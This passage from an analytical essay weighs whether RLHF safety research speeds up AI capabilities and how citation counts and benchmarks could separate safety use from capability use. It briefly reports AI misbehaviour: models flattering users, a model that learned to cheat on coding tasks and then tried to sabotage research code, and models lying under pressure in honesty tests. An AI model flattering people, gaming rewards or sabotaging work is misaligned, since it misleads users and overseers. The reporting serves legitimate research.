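If A = 10%, safety research does as much harm as good at B = 1, and ten times as much harm as good at B = 10. Christiano agreed that spillover would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if it were 10. He said many others in AI safety seemed to put B at around 1, or even at 10 for what they considered good alignment work, and called this the most interesting disagreement.

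B is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Counting researchers gives a figure for A, at least after agreeing on a definition, and C depends on how much other useful preparation is going on in the world. But B depends on what each project leads to, which varies enormously. In a hypothetical field of 100 equally sized projects, 99 might have a B of 0.05 and one a B of 50. The average B is then about 0.55, which with A = 10% and C = 10 makes the harm 55% of the benefit. An estimate based on typical projects, which are nearly harmless, could be far too low because it misses the one that causes most of the harm.

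Christiano's estimate of his own influence suggests that counting every researcher equally, as the formula does, is a real problem. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. A speedup of 0.3% over four years is a little over four days, which matches his estimate of a few days. That is still far more than an average AI researcher contributes. The estimate covers early language-model training as well as RLHF, so one can't turn it into a value of B for the RLHF papers.

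Christiano thought his formula still overstated the importance of spillover. He argued that capabilities research is less than 30% of what speeds AI up, because better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce also contribute. He estimated the harm at closer to 1% of the benefit. He also thought that avoiding every safety topic with a commercial use would set safety research back. If 30% of topics were off limits, researchers would crowd into the rest, and he guessed that this would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less research.

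The formula also assumes that safety research works. Christiano suspected that many people who worry about spillover really believe that the research in question does little for safety. If it does little, it would be a poor choice even with no spillover.

### Safer models and earlier deployment

AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer. Companies immediately use any better way of making a system do what people want to ship products and build tools for their own developers. An obedient model can help a programmer build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding how a model works internally help developers improve it. A truthful model will also give truthful answers to someone building an unsafe system.

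Critch argues that nobody can tell whether a technical advance is good for humanity without considering who will use it and for what. He doesn't conclude that such research is bad. He thinks faster progress can sometimes make people safer, and he was pleased that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because the release helped the public come to terms with what was happening.

One reader accepted this but still defended research on obedience. If the greatest danger is an AI system that destroys the world because nobody could specify its goals properly, better obedience will probably help even if it speeds up AI development. Better obedience matters less if the greatest danger is an obedient system in the wrong hands. Another reader made an exception for work that improves safety culture, such as alarming demonstrations and tests for dangerous capabilities. *Agentic Misalignment* fits that description.

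In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes a related problem he calls the "ditch of danger". A company has no reason to release a very badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and profitable well before anyone can trust it. The company then has a reason to release it, because it keeps the profits but shares the risk of a catastrophe with everyone else.

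Whether adopting a safety method reduces risk depends on how cautious developers would have been without it. Suppose a company will release a system only if it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, and safety research reduces that chance from 5% to 0.5%. The research then leads the company to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, which exposes the public to a new 0.5% risk. But if the company or a competitor would have released the system at 5% anyway, the research cuts the risk by 90%.

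Whether capability use counts for or against a paper also depends on the kind of risk. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) worries less about AI escaping human control than about people using very capable systems to make weapons. One company's careful training does little to prevent this if others can undo it. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful for producing agents that could cause a pandemic. If Nielsen is right, the spread of RLHF makes AI more useful everywhere but protects people only from models whose owners want to keep the safeguards.

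### What preference training fixes and what it leaves

Adoption is itself a safety benefit only if RLHF makes deployed models safer rather than just better at looking safe. Critics say it hides problems, because people reward answers that look good to them, so a model can learn to avoid visible faults while keeping the ones its raters miss. Christiano conceded that some bad outputs look fine, but he doubted that holding RLHF back would push companies towards deeper solutions, since they could cover up most of the same faults with cruder methods.

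Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the clearest example of a fault that raters can encourage. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI attributed part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Before the full release, the update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the users who tried it had seemed to like it.

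Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models from several companies endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more. Training a model on such ratings will tend to reward flattery unless developers correct for it.

RLHF isn't the only cause of sycophancy. When Anthropic tested models of different sizes in 2022, the large ones were sycophantic even without RLHF, presumably because they had learned it from human writing. Preference training can reduce such a fault if raters recognise and penalise it, or make it worse if they enjoy it.

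A second weakness is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as trying to sabotage research code. After ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools.

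This supports the critics' claim that RLHF can hide problems, but the same experiment also gives RLHF's defenders some support. Safety training worked much better when it covered a wider variety of situations, so the failure came partly from the training's coverage, which developers can change. The researchers had also deliberately made their model likely to cheat, so the experiment doesn't measure how often RLHF hides problems in products.

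Trained models can also show values that nobody seems to have chosen. Ngo cites a finding that GPT-4o's stated preferences implied that it valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American lives. He says the cause is hard to trace, so one can't attribute this to RLHF. But the model still showed this odd valuation after OpenAI's extensive preference training.

Recent evidence supports a moderate version of the view that adoption is a benefit. Preference training improves the behaviour that raters see and care about, in situations similar to those used in training. This is valuable to ordinary users and reaches everyone who uses the product. Preference training protects much less against faults that raters like or cannot detect, or that appear only when a model does a different kind of work. People who worry about catastrophe care most about these faults, and Christiano himself had expected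 basic RLHF to struggle with them.

### What each view implies for a citation count

Someone who sees adoption as the benefit can treat a high citation count as a rough sign of how far a method has spread, but still needs to estimate how much risk each use removes. A thousand papers that use RLHF to make models refuse dangerous requests could reduce risk more than ten thousand that use it to make answers more pleasant. On this view, the most important uses may be inside companies, and citation counts leave out most of those.

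For someone who sees adoption as harmful, many of the same citations count against the paper, though they should not all count equally. An early citing paper that leads a company to try RLHF may speed up AI, while one that mentions RLHF years later, when every developer already knows the method, probably has almost no effect. Most of InstructGPT's citations came after ChatGPT, so treating each one as a small additional harm would greatly exaggerate the total harm.

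If others would soon have done the same work, a paper's benefit and harm don't grow in proportion to its citation count. Suppose another group would have published an equally good method 18 months later. The original paper then deserves credit or blame only for what changed because the method arrived 18 months sooner, even if researchers cite it for decades. For RLHF, that means asking how long the head start was (which citation counts don't show), what safety researchers learned during it, and how much sooner companies released better chatbots.

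## Separating safety use from capability use by looking at the citing papers

Anyone judging a safety paper by its adoption, whether favorably or unfavorably, needs to know what people used the paper for. The citing papers contain some of that information. Their titles and abstracts show their topics, the sentence around a citation shows why they mention the work, and their reference lists show how papers connect to one another. Researchers have methods for analyzing all of this, although they designed most of these methods for other purposes.

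### Counting citations from safety papers

The simplest method is to list the papers that cite a work and apply a rule for deciding which of them are about AI safety. A person, or more often a language model, reads each title and abstract and labels the paper. This gives the number of safety citations and the safety-citing share, which is the fraction of citing papers that are about safety.

Suppose paper P, with 20,000 citations, describes a training method that spread throughout machine learning, and paper Q, with 600, describes a kind of failure that mostly interests safety researchers. A classifier flags 5% of the papers citing P and 70% of those citing Q as safety papers. That makes 1,000 safety papers citing P and 420 citing Q, so P seems to have had more than twice as much influence on safety research.

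But classifiers make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 90% of the real safety papers and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If N is the number of citing papers and T is the number that really are about safety, then

flagged = 0.9 × T + 0.03 × (N − T)

and solving for T gives

T = (flagged − 0.03 × N) / 0.87

For P this is (1,000 − 600) / 0.87, or about 460. For Q it is (420 − 18) / 0.87, or about 462, so P's lead disappears. Nearly 590 of P's 1,000 flagged papers were false alarms, compared with about four of Q's 420. P has so many because the classifier wrongly flags 3% of papers on other subjects, and more than 19,000 of the papers citing P are on other subjects.

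The corrected number for P is also fragile:

| False-alarm rate | Safety papers citing P | Safety papers citing Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 682 | 464 |
| 3% | 460 | 462 |
| 4% | 233 | 460 |
| 5% | 0 | 459 |

Changing the false-alarm rate by one percentage point in either direction puts P far ahead of Q or far behind it, while Q's count hardly changes. Anyone using this method on a heavily cited paper therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, and on papers that cite that work. A classifier that rarely mislabels weather-forecasting papers as safety papers may often mislabel papers on reward models. For InstructGPT, each percentage point of false alarms would add almost 200 papers to the safety count.

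For such a paper, it may be better to read a random sample by hand. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen citing papers are about safety, the true share is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%. For P, that would be 760 to 1,300 safety papers. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on a classifier's unknown error rate.

### What share to expect by chance

If 5% of the papers citing a method are safety papers, that share could be high or low, depending on how common safety papers are. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). A 5% share would therefore have been ten times the overall share in 2020 and slightly below it in 2025.

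Citations arrive over several years, so the comparison has to be made year by year. Suppose P received 2,000 of its citations in 2023, 6,000 in 2024 and 12,000 in 2025, and the shares of safety papers in those years were 1.5%, 4.0% and 6.4%. If safety researchers were as likely as everyone else to cite P, about 1,038 of the citing papers, or 5.2%, would be about safety. The corrected figure of 460 is less than half of that. P has many safety citations only because it has many citations overall. Q's corrected share of 77% is far above the share of safety papers in any year.

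This comparison works only if both figures are based on the same definition of safety. The ten conferences are also a poor guide to citations from places like medical journals, where safety papers are probably rarer.

Silva's procedure shows how much the labels can depend on details. A language model first screened every title and abstract and marked 3,172 papers as safety research. In a second pass, a model judged how central safety was to each paper and dropped those that treated it as a side note, which left 2,182. A model from a different company repeated both steps on samples that included ethics papers. Agreement between the models, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.89 for the screening but only 0.46 for whether safety was central, partly because most papers passed the second test. That test matters a great deal for RLHF, because many papers that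 cite it mention alignment once and are otherwise about something else.

Another weakness of the share is that it falls when a method becomes popular outside safety research. If 10,000 papers about commercial chatbots started citing Q, its share would drop from 77% to about 4%, although all 462 safety papers would still cite it. Reporting the number of safety papers together with the share is therefore safer.

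### Who decides what a safety paper is

The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database was an attempt in 2020 to collect all the formal research that safety-focused organisations had produced since 2016, about 360 items. It also includes several hundred other items. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The database lists citation counts from Google Scholar, partly to help donors.

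The compilers' main test was whether the challenge of making transformative AI go well had directly motivated a paper's contents. They left out any paper that someone would probably have written anyway. Relevance to safety was not enough, because far too many papers were relevant. They pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, objected that this test favoured organisations known for safety. The database included AugMix, a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more robust, which had co-authors at DeepMind. It left out a paper from the same year, with the same first author, on how well classifiers work on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. That paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the 2019 list. Steinhardt also said the database lacked several papers on verification, which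 aims to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. He had co-written some of the verification work that the database did include.

One compiler replied that the papers on robustness were borderline, because they would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. The compiler added the missing papers for now but expected a later review to remove them. Steinhardt agreed that someone else would probably have published similar work within three years. But he thought it unreasonable to demand more than that, and said most of the DeepMind papers already in the database would fail the same test.

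He then imagined a small group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, doing the same verification work and attracting little interest from other academics. He thought the database would have accepted that group's papers. It might exclude the real papers, even though they had started a line of research that many people joined, which seemed to him strictly better. The compiler conceded that this could happen, partly because MIRI would have explained the connection to safety, and said the consistent solution was to leave out both sets of papers. The compiler also explained that "motivated" meant the topic was unusually likely to lead to results about the safety of transformative AI, and did not refer to the authors' private intentions.

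Steinhardt suggested including early work that had led to something important for safety. The compiler liked the idea but could not judge which papers qualified. Total citation counts wouldn't help, because the compiler would need to know whether safety papers cited the work, and checking this for every candidate was too much for a side project. Language models have since made the checking much easier, but the method is still circular, because counting safety citations requires a list of safety papers, and deciding which borderline papers belong on that list requires the count.

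The motive test would be especially awkward for RLHF, because anyone who accepts Christiano's claim that others would have developed the method anyway has a reason to exclude his 2017 paper.

Defining safety research by topic also has problems. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for safety research in a map that groups papers by their citation links. They searched for groups containing phrases such as "human feedback" and checked samples by hand, which left eight groups with 15,197 papers. Three of the groups were about reward learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF. Toner and Acharya found that reward learning fitted AI safety less neatly than robustness or interpretability did. Much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users.

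Silva used a narrow definition, centred on aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action. Silva also criticises that definition for leaving out racial harm. Some papers have found that training a model to avoid toxic language can harm speakers of African American English. These papers are generally classed as ethics, so a safety-only count would leave out any that cited InstructGPT.

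On the other hand, 18% of Silva's safety papers were about alignment training, where safety and product quality are hardest to tell apart. A paper that proposes a more efficient version of DPO may describe its goal as alignment but test only whether people prefer the model's answers. A classifier that treats the word "alignment" as proof of a safety purpose will overstate the safety-citing share of the RLHF papers.

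### Sorting citations by function

Classifying a citation's function, meaning its purpose in the text, requires reading the sentence that contains it and often the section heading or nearby sentences. The citing paper's topic isn't enough, because a safety researcher may use RLHF as a routine step and a product team may discuss its risks.

The most widely used labels come from SciCite, a dataset that Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, built from 11,020 citations in computer science and medicine. It has three categories:

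- **Background** (58% of the citations) gives context, as in "companies now commonly train chatbots with RLHF".
- **Method** (29%) means that the authors used something, as in "we trained our model with the InstructGPT procedure".
- **Result comparison** (13%) sets the authors' findings beside earlier ones, as in "our model made fewer errors than InstructGPT".

Crowd workers supplied most of the labels. An expert relabelled 100 of the same citations and agreed with the crowd workers on 86%, so some of the disagreement between a classifier and the dataset also occurs between people.

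Researchers usually score these classifiers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each category, F1 combines the fraction of the classifier's labels that are right with the fraction of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) tested eight open language models and collected the results of earlier systems, including those in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025). The second test in the table, ACL-ARC, uses papers on language processing and has six categories.

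| System | SciCite | ACL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model given only instructions and a few examples, Bezerra and Amancio | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Best language model given only instructions and examples, Koloveas and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Small model trained on labelled citations, Bezerra and Amancio | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| CiteFusion, a combination of several trained models | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The systems were not all tested on exactly the same citations, so small differences in their scores mean little. Bezerra and Amancio tested language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 probably have far more, and would likely score higher with prompting alone.

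The best model in Bezerra and Amancio's test labelled 427 of 1,407 method citations (30%) as background, so someone using it to count how many people had applied RLHF would miss many of them. The classifier also needs the citation sentence, so it can't be used on papers whose full text is unavailable. Using abstracts instead gave much worse results, and using lists of authors never scored above 0.35.

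Other classifiers sort citations by the citing paper's attitude to the earlier work. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes a language model that labels citations as supporting, contrasting or just mentioning that work. Its labels agreed with the majority label of three human annotators at a kappa of 0.60. Koloveas and colleagues argue that citations criticising a paper should generally not add to its measured impact. This is reasonable for a paper whose results turn out to be wrong, but it would be a mistake for RLHF, because a researcher who cites InstructGPT to show that human ratings reward flattery is doing safety research.

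A bigger limitation is that a citation's function doesn't show what the method was used for. If one team uses the InstructGPT procedure to make a model safer and another uses it to make a shopping assistant more persuasive, both papers' citations count as method citations. Separating safety use from capability use therefore requires at least two labels for each citation, one for its function and one for the goal of the citing work.

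### The nearest thing to a published split for RLHF

Nobody appears to have published a split between safety use and capability use for the papers citing Christiano and colleagues or Ouyang and colleagues. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) contains the closest equivalent, for a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues. That paper applied RLHF and released a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness.

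The survey took the 100 most impactful papers that cite Bai and colleagues, excluded four, and sorted the rest first by whether they used the dataset and then by their focus. It divided the papers that cited the dataset without using it into those that treated learning from human feedback mainly as a way to improve capabilities and those that focused on alignment. It divided the papers that used the dataset into those with a safety focus and those that used it only as a benchmark for a new training algorithm.

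Words such as "reward" and "performance" appeared more often than "safety" or "alignment" in the citing papers' abstracts. This suggests that many of the authors had technical interests, but it is weak evidence about purpose, since a paper on reward hacking also uses the word "reward" often. The 100 most impactful citing papers are also not a random sample. If papers that improve capabilities attract more citations, this selection will make capability use look more common than it is.

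The same approach would work for InstructGPT with a random sample of 1,000 citing papers. A 2026 survey of every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019 listed citation network analysis as possible future work. Its compilers labelled 2,328 safety papers, so part of the necessary list already exists.

### Semantic Scholar's "influential" citations

Semantic Scholar already marks some citations as highly influential. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate which cited works had a significant impact on the citing paper, according to *Our Product*, a page about the service.

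The method comes from *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015), which labelled 465 citations between papers on language processing and counted a citation as important if the citing paper used or extended the earlier work. By that standard, 14.6% were important. The study then trained a classifier on features of the citing paper, such as how often and in which sections it mentioned the earlier work, and whether it used phrases like "we follow". At a setting that found 90% of the important citations, about 65% of the citations the classifier picked out were important.

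The independent test by Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Crystal*, was less encouraging. They compared Semantic Scholar's flag with human labels on 1,783 citations. The flag agreed with the labels 70.6% of the time, but a program that never called a citation influential would have agreed 67.1% of the time. The flag caught 53% of the citations that people considered influential, and 58% of the citations it marked were ones people had labeled influential.

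Collison and colleagues did better by showing a language model all of a paper's references at once and asking it to rank them by impact. They repeated this three times in shuffled order and took the most common answer for each reference. With GPT-5.1, accuracy rose to 78.6%. The improvement makes sense because a reference's influence is relative to that of the paper's other references. A single sentence about InstructGPT may look important on its own, but less so if the paper spends three pages on another method.

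Either version could remove many of the passing mentions that inflate the RLHF papers' counts. Neither would show whether the influence concerned safety, since a paper describing a commercial chatbot trained with the InstructGPT method would clearly count as an influential citation. The 2015 classifier also treats a shared author as a sign of importance, on the assumption that people often extend their own earlier work. This could overstate the influence of small groups that mostly cite themselves.

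### Weighting citations by the habits of the citing field

Fields differ in how many references their papers contain. Citing-side weighting corrects for this using only the length of each citing paper's reference list. *How fractional counting affects the Impact Factor* (2010) proposes a version in which a citation from a paper with n references counts as 1/n, and the sum of these fractions replaces the ordinary count.

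Suppose a safety paper is cited by a theory paper with 20 references, a machine-learning paper with 80, and a survey with 400. Each citation's weight is one divided by the number of references, which gives 0.05, 0.0125 and 0.0025. The theory paper therefore counts four times as much as the machine-learning paper and 20 times as much as the survey. Since surveys often mention hundreds of works in passing, this is an easy way to reduce the effect of perfunctory citations. *How well does I3 perform for impact measurement* (2019) explains that some versions instead use the average length of the reference lists in the citing journal.

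The method suits work that spreads between fields because it doesn't require assigning each paper to a field. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) cites a comparison that found citing-side methods preferable to sorting papers into fields, but notes that simple fractional counting left some differences between fields and ignored the age of citations. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) found that the weights produced very high standard errors, which often made differences between institutions statistically insignificant.

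The weights have a more basic problem for separating safety use from capability use, because they don't correct for the size of each field. Each citing paper's weights add up to 1, however long its reference list is, so a field that publishes 100 times as many papers contributes 100 times as much weight. If every paper citing P and Q has 50 references, P scores 400 and Q scores 12, which is the same ratio as before. The weights would help Q only if safety papers had unusually short reference lists. That seems unlikely, since Silva found that 97% of the safety papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where the same conventions apply to all papers.

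### Ranking papers from a safety starting point

Personalised PageRank uses the network of citations around a paper as well as the papers that cite it directly. It is a variant of PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. Applied to research, PageRank models a reader who opens a paper, follows one of its references at random, and repeats this, occasionally starting again from a random paper. A paper's score is the fraction of time the reader spends on it. *Finding Scientific Gems with Google* explains that a citation therefore adds more if it comes from an influential paper or from one with few references.

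In the personalised version, the reader always restarts from a chosen collection. *Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank* (2015) describes this as measuring importance from a particular point of view, and notes that different starting points give different rankings of the same papers. To see machine learning from the point of view of safety research, one would start from a collection of safety papers. The score of paper i is

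score(i) = α × s(i) + (1 − α) × [sum of score(j) / n(j) over all papers j that cite i]

α is the chance of restarting at each step, and n(j) is the number of references in paper j. With m starting papers, s(i) is 1/m for each of them and 0 for every other paper. A computer begins with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. A reader who reaches a paper with no references in the network restarts.

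Suppose the safety collection contains only papers A and B, and α is 0.5. A cites both P and Q, B cites only Q, and neither P nor Q has references in the network. Outside the collection, 20,000 papers on commercial chatbots also cite P, but no chain of references leads to them from A or B. A and B have the same score, S. P gets 0.5 × S/2, or 0.25S, and Q gets 0.5 × (S/2 + S), or 0.75S. The four scores must add up to 1, so S is 1/3, P has 0.083 and Q has 0.25. Q scores three times as high as P, and the 20,000 chatbot papers make no difference because the reader never visits them.

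This approach could also have avoided the circularity in the 2020 database. The compilers could have started from papers that everyone accepted and used citations to give the disputed ones a graded score. A verification paper that later safety research relied on would score well, whatever its authors' motives and wherever they worked.

The ranking still depends heavily on the starting collection. *Statistics in everyone's backyard* (2021) describes starting from papers that a set of papers on one topic cites heavily. In AI safety, that rule would probably select the RLHF papers. Each restart would then credit them with the influence that the method was supposed to measure.

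Old and general papers have an advantage too. *Recommendation on Academic Networks using Direction Aware Citation Analysis* (2012) points out that a reader who only follows references ends up at old papers, because references almost always point to earlier work. It proposes letting the reader also move from a paper to those that cite it. This makes recent work easier to reach, but it would let the reader go from a safety paper to P and from there to the 20,000 chatbot papers. Kücüktunc et al. (2012), in *Diversifying Citation Recommendations*, note that old, well-cited papers keep an advantage simply because more paths lead to them.

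Restarting more often keeps the reader closer to the collection. Google's original algorithm set α to 0.15, restarting on about one step in seven. *Finding Scientific Gems with Google* uses 0.5 for citations, on the assumption that researchers usually follow only short chains of references when compiling their own. Even then, "Attention Is All You Need" would probably rank high, because safety researchers cite it whenever they describe a language model. Dividing each personalised score by the paper's ordinary PageRank would show which papers safety researchers value more than everyone else does.

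### How a safety-only count can reward a closed circle

Discarding citations from outside safety gives safety researchers complete control over the result, which can favour work that only its authors' colleagues find useful. If 20 researchers write 100 papers about a theory that nobody else uses, and each paper cites an average of 20 of the group's earlier papers, the papers will average 20 citations each and have a safety-citing share of 100%, even if the theory is wrong. Personalised PageRank has the same weakness if the group's papers are in the starting collection, because the imaginary reader will keep following citations from one of them to another.

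People who share a specialised problem read and cite one another without any dishonesty, and if few outsiders understand the work, few will notice its mistakes. A method that companies and other researchers try to use must at least work for some purpose.

Some evidence suggests that safety researchers form a fairly closed group. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied coauthorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety specialists. However, they measured the distance between safety and ethics, not the distance between safety and the rest of machine learning, which matters most for RLHF. They also avoided using citations, which they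 considered a noisy sign of how researchers receive one another's ideas.

The field is also becoming less closed as it grows. In the 2026 survey of three machine-learning conferences, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the survey tracked. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The survey may have missed some links, but one small group would find it much harder to dominate a count of all these papers than a count restricted to a few well-known organisations.

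Separating citations by who wrote them would also help. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* describes a free tool that shows whether a citation comes from a co-author, a colleague in the same department or an independent researcher. Q's 462 safety citations would be much better evidence if they came from 200 independent teams than if they came from 15 people who regularly write together.

Software that looks for deliberate citation rings should be used with more caution. *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026) combines the function of each citation with signs such as tightly connected groups and papers that cite each other. It gives a method citation a weight of 1.0 and a ceremonial one 0.1. Honest specialists in a small, new area of safety research would also form a tightly connected group, so the pattern of links alone could make them look suspicious.

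Citations from outside the field are partly a check on such groups, and some also record safety benefits. A hospital team might use RLHF to stop a medical chatbot from recommending dangerous doses, then publish the result in a medical journal without mentioning AI safety. A count limited to citations from safety papers would exclude that citation, along with those from the papers on shopping assistants.

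## Testing whether a method improves safety beyond general capability

Citing papers show who uses a method and, with some work, what for, but not whether it makes AI systems safer. Finding that out requires testing the systems themselves, usually with benchmarks. But a more capable model makes fewer mistakes of many kinds, so it may score better on a safety benchmark even if nobody tried to make it safer.

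In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common it is to present a gain in capabilities as progress on safety, which is what the title means. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

### One score for general capability

Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the results of many models on many capability benchmarks. They used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense.
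2. Put the benchmarks on the same scale. From each result, subtract the average for that benchmark, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' results spread.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted sum of these results that varies most from model to model. A model's weighted sum is its general capability score.
4. Turn every safety benchmark round so that higher means safer, and correlate its results with the general capability score.

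If z(i, k) is the rescaled result of model i on benchmark k, and w(k) is the weight of that benchmark, then

score(i) = w(1) × z(i, 1) + w(2) × z(i, 2) + … + w(12) × z(i, 12)

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. With only two benchmarks that tend to rise together, both weights are 0.707. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and half a standard deviation above on the second would score 0.707 × 1 + 0.707 × 0.5, or 1.06.

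In the real data, this single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 sets of results. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues, adamk said that a plain average would probably lead to similar conclusions.

The correlation in the last step is Spearman's, which compares rankings. It is 1 if the safest models are also the most capable, in exactly the same order, and −1 if the order is reversed. For n models without ties,

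correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

### Which safety benchmarks followed capability

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to follow capability closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

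| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
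| GCG attacks | Refuses harmful requests despite computer-generated text designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation among the capability benchmarks was 0.675, so the top four rows are much like additional capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.40 as low. The correlations are less precise than they look because eight of the 26 models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5 and so not independent.

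Developers once used TruthfulQA to rank models on a public leaderboard. Larger models at first did worse on it, but by 2024 they did better, and a developer could get a higher score simply by training a more capable model. The correlation between score and general capability also depended on how answers were scored. When chat models wrote their own answers, it was 0.33 for truthfulness alone but 0.73 for answers that were both truthful and informative.

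The MT-Bench result implies that an RLHF paper showing only that people prefer a model's answers has measured something close to general capability, even if the method was meant to improve safety.

### What newer models show

The models tested in *Safetywashing* are now several generations old. Later studies confirm that scores on some safety benchmarks rise with capability and others don't, but whether they do depends on the behaviour and how researchers score it.

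The broadest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others in their own category, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative. One bias benchmark, BBQ, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024.

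*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge. It puts a model in a situation with a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement, then asks about the same fact in neutral terms and checks whether the statement contradicts the answer. Across 27 models, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to give more correct answers, but they were no less likely to contradict those answers under pressure.

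Studies of agents also find weak links between safety and general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Arena ratings. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight agents that operate a phone. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks, 53.0% and 52.8%. When they took a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude acted safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. The study excluded cases with no relevant action because an agent can avoid harm simply by failing to operate the phone.

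*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 of the most recent models on applying human rights to people's lives. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score, by 0.54 points, but its score for avoiding harm was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower.

Some of these correlations depend heavily on the scoring rule and the models tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.76 when models were scored by F1, the benchmark's main measure, but 0.16 when they were scored only on how often they recognised harmless records as harmless. The second correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models tested and fell to 0.16 across 20. A published correlation should therefore be accompanied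 by its scoring rule and list of models.

### The same model with and without the method

A correlation across models describes a benchmark. To judge a method such as RLHF, researchers can train two copies of the same base model, one with the method and one without, and otherwise treat them alike. Let dS be the difference in safety score between the two and dC the difference in general capability score. Let b be the number of safety points that usually come with one extra point of capability. The safety gain that capability doesn't explain is

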